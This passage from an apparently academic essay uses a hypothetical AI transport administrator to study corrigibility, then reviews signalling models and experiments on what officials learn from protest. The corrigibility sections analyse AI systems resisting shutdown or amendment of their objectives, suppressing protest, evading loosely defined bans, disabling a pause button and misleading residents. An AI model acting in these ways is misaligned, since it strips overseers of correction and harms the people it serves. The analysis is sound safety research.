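Suppose residents care most about quiet streets, which the machine has never considered. It learns what it can and builds the network it thinks they want. This leaves them 50 units worse off than if there were no buses, and 110 units worse off than if they ran the buses themselves. The machine had still expected 90 units from keeping control, so its uncertainty between hospital access and fares did not protect residents.

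The obvious remedy is to give every possible objective some probability, but that might be too hard to compute in practice. Critics of uncertainty add that they wanted an off switch because they doubted that anyone could write the right list of objectives. Arbital concedes that if designers had a starting distribution that reliably led to the right values, they could tell the machine to improve itself as fast as possible and would no longer need it to accept correction.

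The objection is weaker if the machine is far from having learned all it can, because uncertainty may keep it cautious for years. It is also weaker if the machine learns early that people want to be able to correct it. But a city that relied on either possibility would need to know how much the machine had learned.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Russell objects that in Yudkowsky's argument the machine becomes certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its designers gave every other objective a probability of zero. If they gave it sensible starting probabilities, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that a machine whose objective was slightly wrong might still give people 99.9% of what the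 right objective would, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. But he accepts that a machine with a fixed, "known" objective won't want people to switch it off.

Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself beforehand. He concedes that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so getting a machine to learn them is progress. But nobody has such a rule, and a machine with a faulty one wouldn't let anyone fix it.

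Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The earlier examples of missing features and a reversed sign suggest that it could. Russell's 99.9% is also less reassuring for a city than for one person. If a network worth 150,000 units to residents falls short by 0.1%, the entire loss of 150 units could fall on ten hospital patients, who would lose 15 each.

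### From a fixed mandate to suppression

Now suppose a legislature removes the uncertainty by permanently fixing the administrator's objective as minimising average travel time. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, will protect their objectives from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency. He argued that, without such countermeasures, these systems will also tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

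The argument from a fixed mandate to suppression runs as follows:

1. The machine ranks outcomes by average travel time alone.
2. A march can't change that ranking, because the legislature has already settled the machine's ends.
3. A march can increase travel time by blocking roads, by getting a plan cancelled or by persuading the legislature to amend the mandate.
4. The machine therefore treats protest as a hazard, like snow, and will pay to prevent it if prevention saves more than it costs.

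A machine can have a reason to prevent an amendment to its mandate even if it understands that the legislature made a mistake. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine that learns its programmers intended a different goal still has an incentive to stop them changing its current goal, because the change would score badly by that current goal. Suppose the administrator expects an amended mandate to lose 60 units by its current measure. A march with a 10% chance of bringing about the amendment then has an expected loss of 6 units, however good the amendment would be for residents.

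If a march has a 30% chance of cancelling a plan, and cancellation would lose the machine 20 units, the expected loss is again 6 units. If suppressing the march always works and loses the machine 4 units, the machine gains a net 2 units by doing so.

Protest can still teach such a machine about means, such as the connection that the night buses always miss. If this knowledge is worth 3 units, permitting the march has a net expected loss of only 3. Suppression would cost 4, so the machine tolerates the march. In general, it suppresses a protest if:

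(chance of loss × size of loss) − value of knowledge about means > cost of suppression

Soares and colleagues prove a related result for an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent values shutdown too little, it will give up some value to make people less likely to press the button (Theorem 1). Their model gives the same result as the version of the bus case without the extra knowledge. A plan worth 20 units with a 30% chance of cancellation has an expected value of 14. If the machine gives up 4 units to prevent cancellation, the value is 16.

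One response is to reward the machine when protest cancels a plan. In this example, a reward of about 6.7 units would be enough to remove its reason to suppress protest. But Soares and colleagues also prove that too large a reward for shutdown gives an agent a reason to cause it (Theorem 2). If the reward were 30 units, the machine would gain by provoking a protest, perhaps by proposing to close every bus stop near a school. A reward of exactly 20 units would leave it with no reason to influence the outcome either way, but to set that reward, the legislature would have to know what each plan was worth to the machine.

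### When a machine with a fixed objective would tolerate protest

A fixed objective doesn't always lead to suppression. The administrator would permit a march under any of these conditions, if the rest of the example stayed the same:

- **The march is unlikely to do much damage.** Even if it teaches the machine nothing, suppression stops paying when the chance of losing 20 units falls below 20%.
- **The march supplies knowledge that the machine can't get elsewhere.** If a survey would supply 2 of the 3 units anyway, the march adds only 1, and the machine suppresses it.
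- **Suppression is expensive or unreliable.** If it worked only half the time, the machine would spend 4 units to prevent an expected loss of 3.
- **Cancellation brings enough credit.** The machine then has little to lose if the protest succeeds.
- **The mandate protects protest.** The legislature can penalise suppression or forbid it.

The machine could change several of these conditions itself. It might install enough sensors that marches gave it no new information, or find easier ways to discourage people from marching. Human rulers can do this too, but it might take less effort for a machine that ran the transport system, the permits and the cameras.

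Rights in the mandate may be more dependable, depending on how the legislature writes them. Suppose it imposes a penalty of 10 units for suppressing a march. The total loss from suppression is then 14 units, which is enough to protect the march in the example. But the machine would still suppress a march that had a 30% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, because the expected loss from allowing it is 30. The penalty therefore protects minor protests but not those that threaten something the machine values highly.

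An absolute ban on suppressing protest avoids this problem, but somebody has to define suppression. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception give a machine an incentive to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build a machine that has no incentive to get around the rule, but they don't know how. Similarly, an AI administrator barred from suppressing protest might schedule roadworks along every likely route, or issue permits only for four in the morning.

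### Do most goals favour resistance?

Omohundro's claim covers almost all advanced systems, and several philosophers think it is too strong. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were chosen at random. They would be biased towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their desires. The bias towards preserving desires supports part of Omohundro's argument. But a bias across random desires doesn't imply that any particular agent will resist correction, let alone go to great lengths to do so.

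Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow's work as casting doubt on some of the traditional arguments. They add that an agent may want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States seek power but usually don't destroy all their competitors. An administrator might similarly prefer to move a march to another street rather than ban it.

Other critics question the logic of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the usual argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and finds that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support the alarming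 conclusions.

I think these criticisms weaken the general claim more than they weaken the case of the administrator. A legislature chose the administrator's objective, and residents march because they dislike what it does to pursue that objective. Their protest is therefore much more likely to obstruct this objective than a randomly chosen one. The bus example also defines promoting the goal as raising the expected number of units. If Southan and colleagues are right, the administrator may have no reason to prevent an amendment to its mandate, but it would still have a reason to clear a march off a bus route.

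### Putting deference first

Since both learning and a mandate can remove the uncertainty, some researchers have looked for designs in which a machine accepts correction however certain it is of its objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in every situation where the machine can tamper with its own reward and some outcomes that people consider catastrophic score well.

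Nayebi instead gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the assigned task well.

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a breach of a higher priority. Suppose a bus plan is always worth between −20 and 20 units. Weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 would then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. A machine that acted without waiting would lose 166 units on the first objective and could gain at most 165 on truthfulness, caution and the task together. It would therefore wait even if it were certain that the plan was good and that people would wrongly reject it.

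This removes the weakness in the off-switch game, where a confident machine stops asking. The machine must still learn each objective from data, and learning errors make a breach more likely, although Nayebi proves a limit on the increase. Deference also doesn't guarantee good results. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes an overseer who switches the machine off whenever the overseer's evidence favors doing so. The crowd in the bus example is less vigilant, since it fails to march against 40% of harmful plans.

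The model has only one human overseer. In a city, this would probably be the council or a minister, and the machine would wait for their approval, not the public's. A march would then matter only if it changed the overseer's mind. If the council ordered the machine to break up the march, a machine that put obedience to the council first might do so. The design makes the machine answerable to its overseer, but residents would need other ways to hold the overseer accountable.

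### Indifference to being shut down

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training a machine to have no preference about how long it operates. The machine can prefer one two-year future to another, but has no preference between any one-year future and any two-year future, however much better one of them is.

Thornley illustrates this with a machine that makes paperclips, but the same numbers work for an administrator that makes bus improvements. If the administrator lets residents shut it down, it makes one improvement this year and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more next year. If it resists, it makes none this year but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two next year. A machine that maximises the expected total would resist, because resisting gives an expected 1.8 improvements and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. Thornley's machine instead compares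 futures of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 improvement rather than none if the machine lasts one year, and 3 rather than 2 if it lasts two, so the machine doesn't resist.

The machine therefore won't give up anything to suppress a march whose only effect would be to get it shut down. But most protests don't demand a shutdown. If a march might block a road or cancel a plan while leaving the machine in charge, the machine will operate for the same length of time whether or not it suppresses the march. The earlier calculation then applies, and the machine will give up 4 units to avoid an expected loss of 6. Thornley similarly explains that such a robot could still take care not to be hit by a car.

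Indifference to shutdown can also make the machine reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, a machine can earn 1 dollar legally or steal 2. If it steals, it will almost certainly be shut down before it can earn another 100, but it steals anyway because it ignores how stealing affects the length of time it will operate. The risk of being removed by residents wouldn't deter an administrator of this type from an unpopular plan. Thornley replies that people could shut the machine down and retrain it to care about whatever it had neglected. Retraining is enough after a small theft, but it wouldn't undo harm such as the demolition of a hospital to make room for a bus lane.

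Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way, and the method worked well. The proposal covers only shutdown, so the machine might still resist people who wanted to modify its objective while it was running.

### An objective built on people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that doesn't require the machine to know what anyone wants. The machine tries to increase people's power, which roughly means the number of goals they could reach. It forms no beliefs about which of those goals people have, so it can never finish learning them.

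They measure power in bits. A person who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂(k) bits, so two goals give 1 bit and eight goals give 3. To combine the power of several people, the machine adds up this score for each of them:

score = −2^(−power in bits)

The score rises more slowly the more power a person has. Reducing one person's power from 1 bit to zero lowers the total by 0.5. If another person already has at least 1 bit, no increase in the second person's power can make up for the loss.

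This would protect a single hospital patient from a single commuter, but not necessarily from a crowd of commuters. In the town of 100, suppose the new bus routes take the ten patients from 1 bit to none, which lowers the total by 5. If each of the other ninety goes from 2 bits to 2.1, the total rises by about 1.5, and the machine drops the plan. If each goes from 2 bits to 3, the total rises by 11.25, and the machine goes ahead with the plan.

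Such an administrator would have a reason to permit protest even if it learned nothing from it. A ban on marches takes an option away from people and makes their other goals harder to reach. This reason seems closer to the ordinary case for a right to protest than anything in the off-switch game. But the administrator would weigh this loss of power against other losses, so it might still ban a march that stopped thousands of people from getting to work.

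Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. They say the approach still needs testing in large settings with real people.

They also expect some less welcome behaviour. If the machine thinks it is very helpful, it might disable its own pause button, because pausing it would leave people with less power. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make the people it misleads less able to reach their goals. For example, an AI administrator could permit every march but persuade residents that nobody else planned to attend.

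## Signalling models of protest in political science

The first bus example assumed that a large protest would follow 60% of harmful plans and only 10% of sound ones. Political scientists and economists have built models that explain why those two figures might differ, with a human ruler in place of the machine. Each resident in these models knows something the ruler doesn't, such as that the last bus leaves before the hospital's evening shift ends. Marching is a costly signal, an act that conveys information because people without a strong enough reason would not go to the trouble. The ruler sees how many people marched and infers what they probably know.

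### Who marches

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, showed that self-interested people may march even though each would rather leave it to others. A resident weighs the burden of marching against a personal stake, multiplied by the chance that one more marcher changes the decision. Suppose that in a small neighbourhood each extra marcher raises the chance of the ruler dropping the bus plan by 5 percentage points, and that marching is a burden of 0.5 units. People then march only if they would gain more than 10 units from the plan being dropped. Here are four residents who have privately found out whether a new connection works:

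| Resident | Gain from dropping the plan if the connection fails | Gain if it works | Marches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of any change | 30 | 20 | Always |
| Open-minded, large stake | 20 | −20 | Only if the connection fails |
| Open-minded, small stake | 4 | −4 | Never |
| Supporter of the plan regardless | −20 | −30 | Never |

In Lohmann's terms, the first resident is an extremist who marches to manipulate the leader regardless of the facts. The fourth is also an extremist, but stays at home hoping the leader will decide without the facts. The third is a "rationally apathetic" moderate. Only the second, an activist moderate, acts on private information, so the leader learns from one of the four residents.

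The leader in Lohmann's model understands all this. The leader estimates how many activist moderates turned out by subtracting the expected number of extremists from the number of protesters, and changes policy if that estimate passes a threshold.

Turnout also depends on what people expect of each other. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) gives a numerical example in which ten people can overturn a regime if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 unit to everyone, and each person's burden from taking part is a random number between 0 and 1. Three patterns are self-sustaining: nobody takes part, people take part if their burden is below about 0.036, or they take part if it is below about 0.28. Three or more people turn out 57% of the time under the last pattern and less than 0.5% under the second. People's grievances are the same under both, so a ruler who didn't know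 which pattern they were following could learn little about those grievances if nobody protested.

### Equal crowds in two districts

Suppose an AI administrator proposes similar bus plans in two districts and gives each a 30% chance of being harmful. In both districts, 100 activist moderates will march against a sound plan and 500 against a harmful one. The number of people who march against any change follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, averaging 500 in the east and 900 in the west. A crowd of 1,000 then turns out in each district.

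| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crowd if the plan is sound | 600 | 1,000 |
| Expected crowd if the plan is harmful | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Chance of harm after 1,000 people march | 76% | 5% |

A crowd of the same size raises the estimate in the east and lowers it in the west, so the administrator needs a separate threshold for each district. If wrongly keeping a plan is as bad as wrongly dropping it, the administrator should drop the eastern plan when more than about 885 people march and the western plan when more than about 1,285 do.

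The calculation requires a good forecast of how many extremists will march and of how much that number varies. If the standard deviation in the east were 400 instead of 200, the crowd of 1,000 would raise the estimated chance of harm to only 41%, and the administrator would go ahead.

### What a burden can measure

A resident can tick "strongly oppose" on a survey in a second. Lohmann points out that survey answers vary with the wording and order of the questions, and that nothing rewards people for answering accurately. A march is more credible than a survey because people give something up to join it, and those who care more will give up more.

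But marching is a greater burden for some people than for others. If each marcher still adds 5 percentage points, a resident with a free Saturday, whose burden is 0.5, will march only when more than 10 units are at stake. A resident who would lose a shift, a burden of 2, will march only when more than 40 are at stake. If that resident also has a 5% chance of losing a job worth 100 units, the threshold rises to 140. Turnout therefore reflects free time, money and fear as well as how strongly people feel, which is why the students in the earlier example marched and the hospital patients did not.

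An administrator that knew these burdens could correct for them by treating a marcher who gave up a shift as stronger evidence than one who had the day off. Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, builds a formal theory on this idea and tests it on votes in the US Congress. The correction works less well for people who stay at home. If nobody from the night shift marches, each worker on that shift might have nothing at stake or might have 39 units at stake.

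An AI administrator would also set part of the burden of protesting, through permits, fines and cameras. If a new fine raised everyone's burden from 0.5 to 2, a resident with 30 units at stake would stop marching. An AI that didn't account for its own fine would mistake the lower turnout for consent.

### Marches for and against

People can also march in support of a plan. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995) describes people who can act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and a policymaker who learns from both the actions and the abstentions. One side often has more reason to turn out, as the ten hospital patients had compared with the ninety others in the town who each gained a little. The policymaker allows for this, so the more active side doesn't systematically get its way.

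Suppose an administrator expects an average bus plan to draw 400 opponents and 50 supporters, and this plan draws 400 opponents and 100 supporters. Although opponents outnumber supporters four to one, the marches are evidence in favour of the plan, because twice as many supporters came as expected and no more opponents did. If the administrator had wrongly expected 150 supporters, it would have taken the same turnout as evidence against the plan.

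Lohmann found support for the signalling hypothesis in demonstrations for and against the Gulf War in San Francisco and Kansas City in early 1991. This is some evidence that the theory fits human politics, though the study covers only two cities and one issue.

### When more marchers don't help

Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, proved that when each person's information is too imprecise, a ruler cannot learn from protest, however many informed people there are. This holds even though a majority can be much more accurate than any one of its members. For example, if 101 residents each judge a plan independently and are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

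Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, give a version for a fixed number of citizens. Protesting is free. The ruler and the citizens would agree on the best policy if they knew the facts, but the ruler wants stronger evidence before changing course. No informative protest is possible if:

V < v × (1/r − 1)²

Here r is the probability that one citizen's information is right. V measures the ruler's readiness to change policy. It is the ruler's benefit from dropping a harmful plan divided by the ruler's loss from dropping a sound one, and v is the same ratio for the citizens. Before citizens receive any information, a plan is equally likely to be harmful or sound.

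Suppose a council will drop a bus plan only if it is at least 90% sure the plan is harmful (V = 1/9), while residents want it dropped as soon as harm is more likely than not (v = 1). Under the formula, protest can then be informative only if r is at least 75%.

To see why, suppose that r is 60% and residents plan to march only if their own information is bad. A resident with good information can change the outcome only if one more marcher would just convince the council, bringing its odds of harm to 9:1. The council would count the resident's marching as a report of harm, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Without that report the odds are 6:1, and the resident's good news lowers them to 4:1, an 80% chance of harm. The resident wants the plan dropped if the chance is above 50%, and so marches anyway. Others reason in the same way, so everyone marches whatever they know, and the council learns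 nothing. If r were 75%, removing the report and adding the good news would each divide the odds by 3, bringing them down to 1:1, and the resident would no longer gain by marching.

When the conflict is small enough relative to the quality of the information, the chance of a wrong decision instead falls towards zero as the population grows. Talking before the protest can also help. If ten neighbours share their experiences and all ten found that the connection works, their combined information divides the odds of harm by about 58. They would then stay at home even if the council were close to dropping the plan. But the ten then act as one, so the council receives fewer independent signals.

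Battaglini and colleagues trace the failure to the ruler's inability to commit. Suppose the council could bind itself to drop the plan whenever a majority of the 101 residents marched. A resident's choice would then matter only if the others had split 50 to 50, so each resident would have only their own information to go on. Residents would march honestly, and the council would make the right decision 98% of the time. But if exactly 51 marched, the council would be only 60% sure of harm and would want to break its promise. Residents who foresee this have no reason to march honestly.

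This hurts the council too. If dropping a sound plan loses 9 units and keeping a harmful one loses 1, always keeping the plan has an expected loss of 0.5 units. A binding majority rule would reduce that to about 0.1.

### When free protest is worth less

In *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) extend Battaglini's model by assuming that marching is a burden for some people and a pleasure for others, and that an unpredictable number of activists turn up regardless of the facts. In their model, the burden of marching can make a protest more informative.

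At the council's tipping point of 9:1, a resident with bad news puts the odds of harm at 13.5:1 and one with good news puts them at 6:1. This assumes there are so many residents that removing one marcher makes no difference to the odds. Both residents want the plan dropped, but with 10 units at stake either way, the first expects to gain 8.6 units from dropping it and the second 7.1. If marching is free, both march. If marching is burdensome enough to deter the second resident but not the first, the crowd becomes informative again.

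When protesting carries almost no burden, a protest therefore conveys as much as it can if residents with good news and residents with bad news would want different decisions at the tipping point, but almost nothing if they would want the same decision. An administrator that made objecting as easy as tapping a phone could lose information in the second case. Very strong feelings have the same effect as very low burdens, because people who care enough will march whatever they know.

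Protests can be uninformative even when taking part is burdensome. If a ruler ignores every march, nobody has a reason to act on what they know. Marches then carry no information, so the ruler has no reason to stop ignoring them, and this can continue indefinitely. Whether protest can inform the ruler depends on the ruler's burden of proof, which is the gap between the ruler's initial estimate and the certainty needed to change policy.

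Under their formula, communication can break down suddenly. Suppose the council initially puts the chance of harm at 30%, and residents' information is right 80% of the time. The number of activists has a standard deviation equal to a tenth of the population. The burden of marching is spread evenly across residents from −0.5 to 0.5, with negative values for those who enjoy it, and the right decision is worth 0.1 to each resident. If the council drops plans at a 50% chance of harm, the expected crowds for harmful and sound plans can differ by 1.7 times that standard deviation. If the threshold is 68%, they can still differ by about 1.35 times. At 69%, no informative protest is possible, because when fewer informed residents march, the council has less reason to respond, so even fewer march.

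This makes a confident AI administrator a bigger problem than it seemed earlier. In the bus example, a protest could change the decision only if the machine's initial estimate of harm was between about 14% and 69%, but the example assumed that residents would march in the same way whatever the estimate was. If residents respond to the machine's confidence, protests may stop being informative before the estimate reaches either end of that range.

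Ekmekci and Lauermann also suggest why people often march against airports and highways but rarely for them. If the ruler leans heavily towards one policy and residents' information is imprecise, only a protest against that policy can be informative. So an administrator that strongly favoured its own bus plan shouldn't conclude that nobody wants the plan because nobody marched for it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this holds in a large city. Battaglini and colleagues argue that one marcher's chance of changing the decision becomes tiny, so people stay at home if marching is any real burden and come regardless if they enjoy it. Ekmekci and Lauermann's main model avoids this by assuming that residents care about each other. A resident with a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving 100,000 people 10 units each can expect to do 10 units of good. They also report that purely selfish residents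 face similar trade-offs, although a protest can then withstand less noise. Lohmann concedes that huge turnouts, like the one in Leipzig in 1989, challenge models of self-interested protesters. If people march mainly out of duty or to be with friends, a ruler who infers their private stakes from turnout will be wrong.

### Neighbours with the same information

People who know the same things can coordinate more easily, but they can also leave the work to each other. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, illustrate this with two people on a shared project, and their example carries over to complaints about a bus. Suppose fixing a missed connection is worth 1 unit to each of two neighbours, and complaining is a burden of 0.5. Two complaints always succeed, while one may or may not. The table gives the expected benefit of complaining to a neighbour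 who has noticed the fault:

| Chance that the other has noticed it too | One complaint works 10% of the time | One complaint works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42, stays silent | 0.58, complains |
| 80% | 0.74, complains | 0.26, stays silent |

When people have more similar information, they are more likely to participate if success needs many people, but can be less likely to if it needs few. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) repeats this finding for mass protests. An administrator that gave way to small protests might therefore hear less from residents who all followed the same news, and it would be wrong to take their silence as approval.

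### Breaking the law as a signal

*A Theory of Civil Disobedience* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2015) treats law-breaking as two signals. One is a stronger form of the signal an ordinary march sends. People who risk a penalty show that they care more, just as people who give up a shift at work do. If joining a sit-in means a 10% chance of a 15-unit fine on top of the usual burden of 0.5, only residents with more than 40 units at stake will join.

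The other signal comes from the authority. Protesters may break the law to provoke a response that reveals, mainly to voters, what kind of ruler they have. This works only in what Glaeser and Sunstein call a "sweet spot", where the disturbance is serious enough to draw a harsh response but not so serious that the public applauds that response. They suggest the public would welcome force far more against 100,000 people who brought the city to a halt than against 500 walking in the street. Protesters who aren't trying to provoke anyone choose a mild "epsilon" protest, such as a peaceful march, which mainly shows how many people are unhappy.

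Provocation makes sense for rational protesters if they know something about the ruler that voters don't, or if voters' preferences are distributed so that revealing the ruler's character makes removal more likely. Glaeser and Sunstein think these conditions often don't hold, and attribute much of the disobedience that happens anyway to outrage, over-optimism and poor judgement.

With an AI administrator, the second signal would be useful mainly to whoever can replace or amend the AI. If the AI responded to a sit-in by cutting off the protesters' bus passes, a legislature could learn something about the AI's objective that no published document had made clear. The AI would learn nothing from its own reaction about whether the bus plan was any good.

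### Replacing the ruler with a machine

In most of these models, the ruler knows what to aim for but lacks a fact, such as whether a policy will work. The same mathematics applies if the missing fact is how much residents value the hospital bus, but only if the ruler's objective gives weight to how much they value it. A fixed mandate to cut travel time, for example, would give that no weight.

Residents in Battaglini's model also know how much evidence the ruler requires. If an administrator weighed mistakes exactly as residents do, V would equal v, and the formula would never rule out an informative protest, since any information better than a coin toss makes (1/r − 1) smaller than 1. This is an advantage for a machine built to serve residents, but only if they believe it weighs mistakes as they do. If they suspected that it secretly required 90% certainty, they might protest regardless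 of what they knew, and the machine would learn little even if it did share their weighting. A machine that kept revising its objective would be especially hard to predict.

The ruler must also know how many extremists there are, how heavy each group's burden is and how good people's information is. An AI administrator might have far more data on this than a mayor. It would still face the identification problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because a crowd enlarged by extremists can look the same as a crowd of well-informed moderates.

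The assumption that could change most is that the policymaker cannot commit to a response in advance. A city could write a response rule into the administrator's software, publish it and let outsiders check it. Recent formal work on communication suggests this could be valuable, though none of it concerns AI administrators. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) proves that, in nearly all versions of its model, a decision-maker gains by committing in advance to how it will respond to an informed adviser. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), a decision-maker announces a rule before several informants report, and some such rules make honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning no informant gains by lying when the others are honest.

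This gives a machine a reason to defer that Good's theorem does not. Earlier, a rule that forced the machine to drop any plan that met a large protest lowered the machine's expected value, because residents marched the same way with or without the rule. If the rule leads them to march more honestly, the machine may do better by committing to it in advance, even though it will sometimes drop a plan it would rather have kept.

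The rule has to stay in force even when a case is close. If the machine can rewrite its own software, or the council can patch it the morning after a march, residents again have a ruler who can't commit. A fixed threshold also gives organisers a target, because if they know that 20,000 objections will cancel a plan, they can set out to produce that many.

Some recent theory treats the crowd as a threat to the regime rather than a source of information. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), citizens decide whether to attack a regime that may fall, and some partisans attack regardless of what they know. If no crowd could remove an AI administrator, residents could not rely on that threat and would depend much more on the administrator's willingness to learn from protest.

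## Experiments and voting records on what elected officials learn from protest

Researchers have tested whether people in power treat the size of a crowd as evidence, using experiments with students, online workers and politicians, and records of votes in the US Congress. Elected officials are an imperfect stand-in for an AI administrator because they also have a reason to give way to marchers in order to win their votes.

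Suppose a mayor sees a march and concludes that a bus plan has a 40% chance of being harmful. The plan would gain the city 10 units if it is good and lose 10 if it is harmful, so its expected value is still 2 units. But the mayor expects that ignoring the march would lose votes, which the mayor values at 5 units, and so drops the plan. From outside, it looks as if the march convinced the mayor that the plan was bad. A machine that had the same beliefs but didn't face election would go ahead with the plan.

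### An experiment without voters

Battaglini and colleagues tested their model without elections, on 177 students in a laboratory and 721 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. A computer selected one of two jars at random. The silver jar held 60 silver balls and 40 gold ones, and the gold jar held the reverse. Each citizen saw the colour of one ball from the selected jar and could send one message, "Do not choose the Silver Jar." A policy maker saw how many citizens had sent it and chose a jar. Policy makers earned the most by choosing the right jar and had no voters to please, so if they responded to the messages, it was because they took them as information.

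In the low-conflict version, both sides preferred gold once it was about as likely as silver. In the high-conflict version, the payoffs meant that a policy maker should choose gold only if at least 77% sure of it, while citizens would gain from gold at any chance above 13%. In theory, protest in the high-conflict version should carry no information, as with the council that wanted to be 90% sure. In fact, citizens' messages still depended partly on the ball they had seen. These are the shares who protested in groups of five, across the two experiments:

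| Colour of the citizen's ball | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 89–92% | 83–89% |
| Silver | 12–15% | 35–40% |

If citizens protested only after seeing gold, each message would multiply the odds of the gold jar by 1.5. At the rates in the table, a message multiplied them by about 1.35 under low conflict and 1.17 under high conflict. Policy makers in the laboratory responded less to protest when conflict was high, as the theory predicts, but they still became more likely to choose gold as the number of messages rose from three to five. At the high-conflict rate, five messages out of five made the gold jar about 69% likely, short of the 77% needed to justify that choice. The policy makers therefore trusted the crowd more than a machine with correct beliefs about the citizens would have.

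Battaglini and colleagues then kept the high-conflict payoffs but showed each citizen the balls that all five members of their group had drawn. This made protest more informative, because citizens' messages followed their group's majority much more closely. Policy makers became more responsive in the laboratory, but hardly at all online. The researchers also compared policy makers' decisions with what a policy maker would have chosen after seeing every ball. By this measure, sharing clearly improved decisions online with five citizens, though the evidence was weaker with fifty. In the laboratory, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

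The experiment's main weakness is how little it resembles politics. None of the policy makers held office, and citizens shared their information automatically, so they could not pass on a false rumour. The policy makers were also learning a fact about a jar, which is closer to learning whether a bus connection works than to learning how much patients value the hospital stop.

### An asylum march on the television news

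Real politicians took part in an experiment by Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*. In spring 2015, 269 Belgian national and regional politicians, 65% of those the researchers contacted, each watched two invented television reports about a march for better treatment of undocumented migrants. Each report lasted about a minute. The researchers varied four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly had proposed as the sources of a protest's power:

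- **Worthiness:** The marchers were calm, or some of them broke shop windows.
- **Unity:** Everyone had the same demand, or some had come to call for peace in Syria.
- **Numbers:** More than 5,000 people came, which was more than expected, or about 500 came, which was fewer than expected.
- **Commitment:** This was the second march in ten days and another would follow, or the organisers had no further plans.

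After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important they found the issue, how much they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act. Larger marches raised these ratings by 0.35, 0.28 and 0.44 points respectively. Unity among the marchers raised them by 0.28, 0.35 and 0.35. Calm behaviour raised agreement by 0.38 but had no clear effect on the other two ratings. Commitment had almost no effect, although it made politicians somewhat more willing to mention the march to colleagues.

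A march with all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none. The politicians' existing views mattered far more, with predicted agreement ranging from 2.4 for the least sympathetic type of politician to 8.6 for the most sympathetic. But Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that politicians' prior views changed how much the features of the march moved them.

The weak effect of commitment fits the theory of costly signals poorly, since people who keep coming back give up more than people who march once. But the reports conveyed commitment mainly through a sentence about future plans and through pictures of a clenched fist or of a marcher drinking and smoking, which may have revealed little about what anyone had given up. The effect of numbers fits the theory better. The leader in Lohmann's model compares a crowd with the expected turnout, and the reports described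 the crowd as larger or smaller than expected. Because the researchers always changed the crowd's size and the comparison together, the experiment can't show which one influenced the politicians.

Undocumented migrants can't vote in Belgium's parliamentary elections, so the politicians weren't simply afraid of losing the marchers' votes. But Wouters and Walgrave still give an electoral explanation. They argue that politicians use a march to estimate what a wider public wants, because following public opinion helps them stay in office. On that account, politicians learn from a march how other people might vote. An AI administrator would need to learn what would be good for residents, including those whose votes nobody is competing for.

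The experiment measured intentions on one issue in one country. Each politician also saw two opposite versions of the same march and was told that the two demonstrations had developed differently, which may have encouraged different answers. Seeing a version second lowered agreement by 0.61 points, more than any single feature of the crowd raised it.

### Expecting to find one's own voters in the crowd

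Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, looked more directly at the electoral motive. In spring 2023, 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels each read about one imaginary protest over affordable housing, with either 10 or 500 participants. The protesters either chanted peacefully, or some of them squatted in an empty house and disturbed the neighbours. They demanded either the conversion of a vacant office into housing or simply an end to the housing crisis.

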